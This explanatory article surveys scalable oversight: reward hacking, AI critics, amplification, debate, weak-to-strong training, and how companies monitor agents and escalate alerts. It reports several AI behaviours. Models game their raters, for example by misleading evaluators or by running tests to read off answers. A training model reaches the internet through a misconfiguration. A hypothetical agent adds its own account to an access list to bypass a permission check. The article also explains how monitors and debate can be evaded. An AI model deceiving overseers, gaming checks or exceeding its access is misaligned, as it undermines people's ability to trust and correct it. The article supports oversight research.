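# Scalable oversight and how AI companies could govern it

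## What scalable oversight is and why a company needs it

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems by methods meant to stay reliable even when the systems are more capable than their supervisors or produce more work than the supervisors can check. The supervisor, or overseer, may be a person, another AI model, or both. Researchers have studied the problem since 2016. It is now also a daily management problem for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

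Suppose an AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a code editor to work through a task in many steps, submits a 6,000-line change to its company's software. An engineer has one afternoon to approve it. Nobody can read that much code properly in that time, so the engineer will have to rely on something else, perhaps a summary the agent wrote or a second AI model's opinion.

Real companies are close to this position. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." The best measurements come from outside the AI laboratories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software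 company that had set out to double its code changes per engineer. The volume of changes grew 3.1-fold and the pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment from about 39% to 21%, as AI reviewers took over more of the work.

The company did not have to reverse changes more often than before. This is fairly weak evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because a count of reversals misses most later problems. He and colleagues say it misses incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

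### From scarce feedback to weaker supervisors

The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which listed scalable oversight among five research problems and illustrated it with a robot that cleans offices. The robot's designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training attempt. They therefore use an easily measured signal, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can satisfy by hiding the mess. To make better use of the few careful inspections, the paper proposed showing the robot its true reward on a small share of attempts (a random 10%, in one suggested experiment) and having it learn which easily measured signals predict that reward the rest of the time.

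This version of the problem assumes that a careful review would reach the correct verdict, so the difficulty goes away if the engineer has two weeks instead of an afternoon. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. It defines the task as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". If the engineer does not understand the design behind the 6,000 lines, two weeks may not help much. Similarly, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that human raters in general can grade hard examples badly even with perfect information and extra time.

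Recent definitions mostly follow Bowman and colleagues. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes techniques that may let less capable systems oversee and control more capable ones. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, add that the weaker overseer must be trustworthy. They consider agents especially hard to oversee because an agent's actions take effect while it is still working and its errors accumulate.

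The older problem remains, however. A survey of the field, *AI Alignment* (2023), treats the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the work as separate difficulties, and Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output passes expert understanding. A company has reason to distinguish between these problems when it looks for a remedy, because hiring more reviewers helps when a change is long but not when no one on the staff can understand it.

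### Training from human ratings, and reward hacking

Human judgement enters a model's training largely through ratings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how a small number of ratings could go a long way. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and picked the better clip. The researchers then fitted a second model, the reward predictor, to those choices. The predictor gives each clip a score r, and the scores translate into the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

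P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead for A means about a 73% chance that people will prefer it. Fitting adjusts the scores until these odds match people's actual choices. The system then trains on the predictor's scores, which are available for every attempt, while people continue to rate a few new clips. Human feedback covered less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of it was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip. With language models, raters compare written answers or code instead of clips.

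Training of this kind rewards whatever the predictor scores highly. The predictor imitates the raters, and the raters can be wrong. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and it can start with something the raters fail to notice. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early case in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its success from a single camera view. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping, and the raters approved. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, but they could do so only because someone had noticed the problem.

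*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment much closer to the engineer's situation. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training from ratings.) The researchers had noticed that people checking a program tended to write two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a small code-writing model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Programming students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests of their own. After training, the students approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were barely more often correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model had learned to write programs that were less readable and partly wrong but still passed the students' tests.

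The researchers could detect this because they had the ground truth, the correct verdict established independently of the overseer. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average. The engineer has no such verdict for the 6,000 lines. In Bowman and colleagues' experimental design, experts supply the ground truth. They take no part while non-experts supervise a model, and grade the result only at the end.

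Wen and colleagues built the programming reward to resemble a hurried reviewer, which may have introduced the weakness they found. Their question-answering test is less open to that objection, because one version of its reward came from a widely used public collection of human preferences, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The models were small and the raters had only three minutes per question, so these figures should not be applied to current systems. Reward hacking still occurs in stronger models, however. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), copies of the company's Claude model ran their own experiments. On one task, they had to get another model to predict whether code was correct, but one copy instead ran the code against tests and read off the answers. The researchers caught the shortcut and disqualified the result.

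### Training, testing and watching

A company can use the same kind of judgement to train a model, test it before release, and monitor it in use, but the conditions differ considerably across the three.

When a model is trained on people's approvals, each mistaken approval makes it slightly more likely to repeat the fault. People also can't make nearly as many judgements as are needed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that limited, expensive human oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case but could still let through rare and serious failures. It proposes giving most of the judging to a cheaper AI model, which can cover far more cases. That model will be less accurate than human judges, and usually weaker than the model it judges.

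Testing before release is the easiest of the three for the overseer, because testers choose the cases and can arrange to know the answers, for instance by planting a fault in some code and seeing whether the agent reports it. But tests only partly resemble real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for long periods without help. The company's existing tests missed unwanted behavior that later appeared during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

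When a model is in use, there is no answer key and its actions have real consequences. The overseer is a monitor, which is a person or system, often another AI model, that reviews what the model does. Many monitors also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes while working on a task. Suppose the agent writes in its chain of thought that a permission check is blocking its work, and that adding its own account to an access list would get around the check. A monitor that catches this sentence has found the important part of the change without understanding the rest. This method works only as long as models write such sentences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls a model that writes down its intention to cheat more "monitorable" than one that leaves it out.

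Monitoring is also the use furthest along in practice. OpenAI monitors its frontier models across most internal and external deployment. Research protocols such as debate, in which AI models argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, are more elaborate, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using one in production.

### What a company has to decide

A good monitor alone does not give a company oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as something an organisation sets up deliberately, as one safety layer within a larger risk management system. It also considers the risks that human intervention creates. The company has to decide who checks what, with which tools, how much checking is enough, and who may stop the work, and the engineer with the 6,000 lines cannot decide any of this alone.

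People disagree sharply about who should check what. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has fully adopted the first view, and its instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), an opinion paper, proposes a compromise in which people judge the decisions and contracts that a change must respect, which are few and short, and software checks the change against them. For the 6,000-line change, the engineer might approve a one-page statement of what the new code may access. This seems sensible, but it relies heavily on the automated check. If that check misses the extra account on the access list, no person will look at the line.

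Oversight tools cost money, and setting thresholds for how much checking is enough is even harder. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Bodkin and colleagues observe that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how far AI has automated their research, but that neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.

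The agent may well know more than the person who has the right to stop the work. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* argues that an agent that predicts the consequences of a decision better still has no claim to make it, because the decision trades off costs, risks and obligations for which the project's owners have to answer.

### The path of a warning

OpenAI has published enough about its arrangements to show how a warning about the 6,000-line change might be passed on. Suppose the agent is working inside OpenAI and has just written the sentence about adding its own account.

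According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's monitoring system first passes most activity through small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes straight to an AI reviewer, which examines the agent's recent reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.

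OpenAI aims to alert people within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at the same time. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively, within another 30 minutes, that the alarm is false. They are therefore expected to pause it if they are still unsure, which matters when the people on call cannot read the whole change in time.

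Stopping a research job can be quick. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that authorises each research job's requests for model output. Once it receives an order to end a job, it cuts off further output within 35 seconds. Either a person or a monitoring system can send that order.

An incident at OpenAI shows the early stages in practice. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* appears to cover the same incident. It reports that OpenAI paused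 training of its most advanced models and kept them off the internet when training resumed in October.

A pause on that scale depends on whether the company's safeguards are good enough for the model to continue at all, while ending one job depends only on whether that agent should stop. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in 2025 that an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and that management makes the final decision. Executives can therefore proceed despite a clear warning from the safety staff.

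The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above management and has had the power to delay a release over safety concerns since 2024, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that the advisory group "may" review its determinations and that the committee may oversee them, so it is unclear how many warnings reach the committee. When one does, the members see a few paragraphs in a briefing instead of the 6,000 lines. They are even less able than the engineer to check the code, so they depend on the monitor having caught the right sentence and on everyone in between having passed it on accurately.

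## Critique, task decomposition and debate

When a person cannot check a piece of work alone, another AI model can help by listing faults in the work, answering smaller questions about it, or arguing against the model that produced it. These methods all assume that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly.

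### Critiques written by AI

A critique model receives a question and an answer, and writes comments on the answer's faults. The overseer reads the answer and the comments, then gives a verdict. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder named /safedir, and its code checked whether the file's path began with that name. The critique model commented that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer could easily have missed that fault before reading the comment, but can confirm it quickly afterwards.

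In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models on human-written critiques of short summaries. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws, and when a summary was deliberately misleading, they found the intended flaw 50% more often. However, the models were better at detecting that an answer was flawed than at explaining the flaw, and this gap did not clearly narrow as models grew. A critic might therefore give the engineer's 6,000-line change a low score without mentioning the extra account on the access list, leaving the engineer with nothing specific to check.

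As with other model outputs, the people rating a critic's critiques during training may not know which ones are right. McAleese and colleagues addressed this by having contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique had to mention. To keep the bugs difficult, they looked for ones that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The researchers trained a reward predictor on the rankings and used its scores to train the critic.

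The resulting model, CriticGPT, belonged to the GPT-4 family, so its scores are out of date. Raters preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. The reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' weaker results mostly to shorter reviews, and expect that some people could beat the model.

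CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems and invented more false ones, so the researchers sampled 28 candidates per program and kept the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + (length weight × number of passages criticised)

A higher length weight makes a critique more complete but also produces more false alarms. Anyone deploying a critic has to choose that weight based on how much time reviewers have for false alarms. Reviewers who started from the critic's draft and deleted what they disbelieved caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer invented bugs.

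### Splitting a judgement into smaller ones

Even with a critique, the overseer still has to judge the whole answer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a procedure in which the overseer has to judge only a small piece at a time.

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the 6,000-line change gives anyone new access. The engineer splits this into smaller questions, such as which files deal with access and what each one allowed before the change. Copies of the current model answer them, and the engineer combines the answers. The model then trains to produce the combined answer in one step. In the next round the copies are slightly better, so the engineer can take on a slightly harder question. To save the engineer's time, a second model learns to imitate how the engineer splits questions and combines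 answers, and does most of the splitting.

The researchers tried this on five toy problems. One was to work out where an item ends up after 64 items are shuffled the same way many times. A question about 16 shuffles can be split into asking where the item is after 8, then where another 8 would move it from there. Amplification learned all five problems almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems.

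However, a fixed algorithm split the tasks in these experiments, and Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split real tasks. For real tasks, they rely on an analogy with organisations, where teams often outperform individuals. They also point out that the improvement can be small, since a model can learn from ten copies of itself that together do only 10% better than one copy.

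Recursive reward modelling, from Leike and colleagues, uses helpers in a similar way but trains on ratings. A first model learns from unaided human ratings. It then helps people rate a second model, which helps them rate a third, and so on. For a model that writes novels, the helpers might summarise the plot and check the grammar, and a person would rate the novel using their reports. Leike and colleagues describe this as a form of iterated amplification.

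When an evaluation is split into smaller questions, those questions have to cover everything that matters. If the helpers report on the speed and correctness of a code change but nobody asks about access rights, the model that wrote the change earns nothing for respecting those rights and may change them in any way that raises its score. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose what to check and another look for omissions.

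It is also unclear whether errors accumulate from one level of task decomposition to the next. If an answer needs four correct sub-answers, each independently right 95% of the time, it will be right about 81% of the time. If each of those sub-answers instead depends on four others with the same 95% accuracy, the figure falls to about 44%. Real systems may do better, since a person combining the answers can notice contradictions, but nobody has shown that such corrections happen as fast as errors accumulate.

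### Debate

In amplification the person has to think of the right sub-questions. An engineer who does not think to ask about the release script will not hear about it. Debate gives that job to an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic protocol:

1. Two AI models see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two may agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
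4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model made the truest and most useful statements.
5. One model's win is the other's loss, and both train to win.

Both debaters can be copies of the same model, which keeps them equally strong. After training, the model can answer directly, without a debate. The method relies on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question to be tested by experiment.

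Suppose the question is whether the 6,000-line change is safe to merge. The defender says yes, and the challenger says no because the change adds the agent's own account to an access list, which would let the agent alter customer records. The defender replies that the list applies only to the test system. The challenger says the release script copies the list to the live system. The defender answers that the script skips accounts marked as temporary. The challenger then quotes the line that adds the account, which doesn't mark it as temporary. The engineer checks that line and rules for the challenger.

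The engineer has read one line out of 6,000. The quotation has to be genuine, so the system must show the engineer the real file and not a debater's version of it. The debaters also have to stick to one argument. A challenger that drops its argument about the access list and raises a different worry has conceded the point and loses. This rule keeps debates short, but it means that a win for the defender shows only that one objection failed. That win is good evidence that the change is safe only if the challenger would have used a better objection had there been one.

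### What the theorem says

Irving and colleagues made this argument precise with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human with a polynomial-time judge, a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. H denotes the judge's verdict on a question q, with 1 meaning yes.

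- Working alone, the judge can answer only the questions it can compute as H(q). These form the class P.
- If a model may offer a solution x, the answer is yes when there is an x with H(q, x) = 1. These questions form the class NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check.
- If an opponent may then object with y, the answer is yes when there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

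Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can also grow as a power of the question's length, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. The result assumes that each debater always makes the best available move.

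Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a debate about a hard question. Suppose a debater claims to know how many primes there are below 2^30 (roughly a billion). It must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, which determines the number in the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and the opponent points to a false one. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds, only a single number is in dispute, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A perfect opponent can therefore expose any false total, even though the judge does only some additions and one test.

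Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because real judges make mistakes and real debaters do not play perfectly. In their own small experiment, a judge network tried to recognise handwritten digits from four or six visible pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time with six and 48.2% with four. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9% with six and 85.2% with four. In these debates, the liar had to name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, accuracy averaged 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Much of the benefit therefore came from making the liar commit to one answer.

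### Obfuscated arguments

A real opponent may not know which half of the range contains the error, as a perfect one always would. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into parts, at least one of which must be wrong, but neither debater can feasibly find out which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater nevertheless claims that it is, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows this is false, but to identify a range that contains a factor, it would have to factor the number. The security of a widely used form of encryption depends on nobody being able to do that, so the opponent can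 only guess. With eight ranges per round and five rounds, guessing finds the flaw about once in 8^5 = 32,768 debates.

Something similar could happen with the code change. Suppose both models have seen the new software fail once in ten thousand runs. The defender divides the code into hundreds of pieces and says each one is sound. The challenger is sure something is wrong but cannot say where, and almost any piece the engineer opens will look fine. The engineer would struggle to tell this argument from a long honest one. The same problem has occurred in debates between people about physics questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues think training could well lead models to argue this way.

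One remedy is to require the whole argument in a form that people can check, though this is often infeasible. In the protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, but the debaters must write everything out. For a code change, that means documenting how and why every piece works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can check may be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

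### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the splitting but turn the challenger into an estimator. Instead of finding the flaw, it only has to give reasonable probabilities, and the other debater, the prover, has to show that those probabilities are wrong.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. The prover earns more when that probability agrees with its answer.
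2. The prover splits the claim into parts. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover picks one part and says whether the estimator's figure for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that part in turn, and the estimator gives new figures. The prover wins or loses points according to the gap between the old figure and what the new ones imply.
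5. In the last round, human judgement of a small claim takes the place of the new figures.

The average reward in each round is

weight × direction × (new implied probability − old probability)

where the direction is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 otherwise. Suppose the estimator gave 0.90 to the claim that the login module is safe. The prover says this is too low, and the estimator's figures for the module's parts imply 0.97. The prover gains 0.07 times the weight, and the estimator loses the same amount.

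Suppose the prover hides a flaw in one of a claim's eight parts and neither model can tell which. The estimator can give each part a 7/8 chance of being sound while giving the whole claim almost no chance, because it expects exactly one part to fail. Whichever part the prover picks is probably sound, so the estimate is off by only an eighth. If the prover hides the flaw again in the same way, the next estimate is off by about a sixty-fourth. The prover therefore can't show a large error in the estimates, and it has already lost the opening reward.

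An honest prover is protected against an estimator that gives a true claim too low a probability, because the estimator must either contradict itself in a later round or face the human check at the end. Later rounds carry more weight, so the prover's gains there outweigh its earlier losses.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, and the most restrictive is stability. An argument is stable with factor ρ if, when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion that most studies support it, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. If a conclusion needs all eight of its parts to be true, ρ is 8, because a one-in-eight chance of error in each part can make the conclusion certain to be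 false.

This poses a difficulty for security reviews, because "no line in this change opens improper access" is a claim of the second kind, which one bad line makes false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have the prover supply enough tests that the conclusion holds even if any single test is in doubt. That seems realistic for showing that software works, but much harder for showing that it allows no improper access.

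The prover must also be able to answer every part of an honest argument correctly, and the final human verdict must be right. The estimator may need more computing power than the prover. The bound in the proof contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts per round, which is 64 for two parts and about 17 million for eight. The guarantee applies to average rewards after successful training, so the judge may still be wrong on a particular question.

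If an honest argument is unstable, the prover loses even though it is right. When the stability assumption fails, people therefore reject good work, but dishonest arguments still lose on average. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer recommendations for experiments with language models but report no experiments of their own.

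### Experiments with language models

Many experiments on debate have hidden information from the judge, such as a story that only the debaters could read, so a debater could win by quoting the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Khan and colleagues found gains from debate in this setting in 2024, and that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the benefit probably came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, had weak models judge stronger ones on mathematics, code and logic, and found smaller gains.

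Both studies compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. Some earlier studies made consultancy look worse by having the consultant defend answers it would not have chosen.

In a May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and no model had to argue for a position it did not hold. A stronger model solved a problem and defended its solution. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which first said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, a kind of label that could be used as a reward in training. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with known answers.

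The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly even if most answers are right. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judges that checked: consultancy | Judges that checked: debate |
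|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge approved (the miss rate) by 7.3 to 10 points. The share of correct answers that the judge rejected (the false alarm rate) hardly changed. Reducing misses is more useful for training than reducing false alarms, because approving bad work teaches a model to repeat it. However, the first figure in the table depends partly on the prompt's wording, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

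Every debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, as Leike and colleagues' assumption requires, but this did not predict where debate would help. Debate helped where the critic was better at checking answers than the judge was when shown only the answer, and where the judge tested the critic's objections. In the two cases where debate failed, the critic was no better at checking than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said.

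Judges that saw only the critic's opening speech agreed with judges that saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so later speeches added almost nothing. For labelling answers, the useful part of debate was therefore a single independent critique, which is much like McAleese and colleagues' method and takes less compute than a full debate.

This is the best current evidence on debate for reward labels, but it leaves the main safety question open. Nobody had trained these debaters to win, so a critic had no particular reason to mislead. In the successful pairings, the judge's score also stayed within 3 points of the critic's, which suggests that the judge mostly adopted a good critic's verdict. This helps when the critic is honest but could be a weakness otherwise. Rebuttals might also matter more against a dishonest critic. The evidence covers only five pairings, all tested on tasks with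 answers that a program could verify. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking whether the critic beats the judge on the intended work, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says, before anyone relies on debate.

Developers can also use debate to train models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that this training helped judges reach the correct verdict more often. That improvement does not by itself show that the trained model has become honest, which a safety case built on debate would have to establish.

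### Learning from the judge's verdicts

Most theory about debate also leaves out training and analyzes who wins when the debaters already know what will persuade the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how debaters could learn the right answers from verdicts alone. In its model, questions arrive one at a time. One debater proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know the set of possible judges but not which one they face, and they never see the true answer. The paper measures success by how few wrong answers they propose over time.

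Debaters sometimes learn better when they cooperate than when they oppose each other. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes but adversarial debaters can never learn. Cooperation helps because the opponent raises the objections that reveal most about how the judge decides, rather than those that win.

Cooperation is hard to reconcile with the purpose of debate, though. Lechner and colleagues assume that the cooperating debaters want to find the truth, which an overseer cannot assume. Irving and colleagues rejected shared rewards because two debaters that are both rewarded for appearing honest could agree on a consistent set of lies.

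The new theory also shows that a few errors by the judge can lead to many by the model. For any constant d greater than 1, there are problems on which the best fixed strategy makes at most d mistakes when the judge is always right, but every learner makes at least some fixed multiple of d × k mistakes when the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each attempt, k wrong labels need cause only about k mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. If the fixed multiple were one and d were 10, a judge that erred on 2% of debates could leave the model wrong on 20% of questions. These are worst cases, and Lechner and colleagues do not show that code review is one of them. Still, a company cannot assume that a judge that is right 98% of the time will train a model that is right equally often.

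## Training a stronger model with weaker supervision

Critique and debate are meant to improve the overseer's verdict. Weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels or feedback, is meant to produce a good model even when the verdict is flawed. In experiments with language models, the stronger model often makes fewer mistakes than there are in the labels it learned from, although Lechner and colleagues' worst cases suggest that this kind of training should work poorly.

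### The experiment and its measure

Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a model far more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore let a weak model stand in for the people. Their experiment at OpenAI has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task. Its accuracy on test questions is the weak score. The small model then labels new examples, with some errors.
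2. Train a large model on those labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the task is to say whether a code change is safe. The small model is right 60% of the time. The large model is right 90% of the time when trained on correct answers and 75% of the time when trained on the small model's labels. PGR is then (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the large model does no better than the small model that labeled its training data, and a negative PGR means that it does worse. PGR differs from accuracy, so even with a PGR of 0.97, the large model in this example would be wrong on about 11% of changes.

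A student can outperform its teacher because a large model has usually learned a great deal about code before anyone trains it for this task. The weak labels only have to indicate which of the distinctions it can already make is the one its trainers want, rather than teach it what safe code looks like.

### What the first experiments found

In almost every pairing that Burns and colleagues tried, the student did better than its teacher, but the size of the improvement varied widely. On 22 sets of language questions, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the weakest teachers. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward predictors, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. The reward predictor result is the most relevant to oversight, because human ratings enter training through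 reward predictors. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training from ratings will probably work poorly for models more capable than people.

Students also learned their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

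One remedy adds a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confident predictions, even where they contradict the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It sometimes made results worse when the two models were close in ability. EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the experiment and tried several improvements. Only a version of this remedy showed possible signs of helping consistently.

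A company would probably want to train a model on changes that its reviewers can judge, and then rely on it for changes they can't. This is risky. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that weak supervision works much less well when the test cases differ from the training cases, and that the stronger model sometimes performs worse than its weaker supervisor.

### Nine AI agents work on the problem

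AI companies are using AI to do a growing share of their research, and in April 2026 Anthropic published an attempt to have it do this research too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count roughly measures its size. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people had preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23.

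Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days (800 agent-hours) and reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent ran experiments in an isolated environment, shared findings and code with the others, and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. The researchers had removed the correct answers from the agents' environments. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, Anthropic reports, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached only about triple the human result.

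Several of the agents' methods use the strong model to correct the weak labels. One estimates how often the teacher is wrong in different circumstances, such as when its confidence is low or when the strong model consistently favours the other answer. It converts each label into a probability and trains the student on those probabilities, in two rounds, and it reached 0.78. Another reached 0.75 by keeping only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's grouping of similar examples.

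Like the confidence term, these methods let the strong model's judgement override its supervisor's. This is a drawback for safety, because overriding the supervisor helps only if the strong model is honest as well as better informed.

The 0.97 figure is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and so tune their methods to the test questions. Results on new tasks are a better measure. The researchers applied the best method to two other tasks, adjusting its settings but not its design. It scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human baseline. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code.

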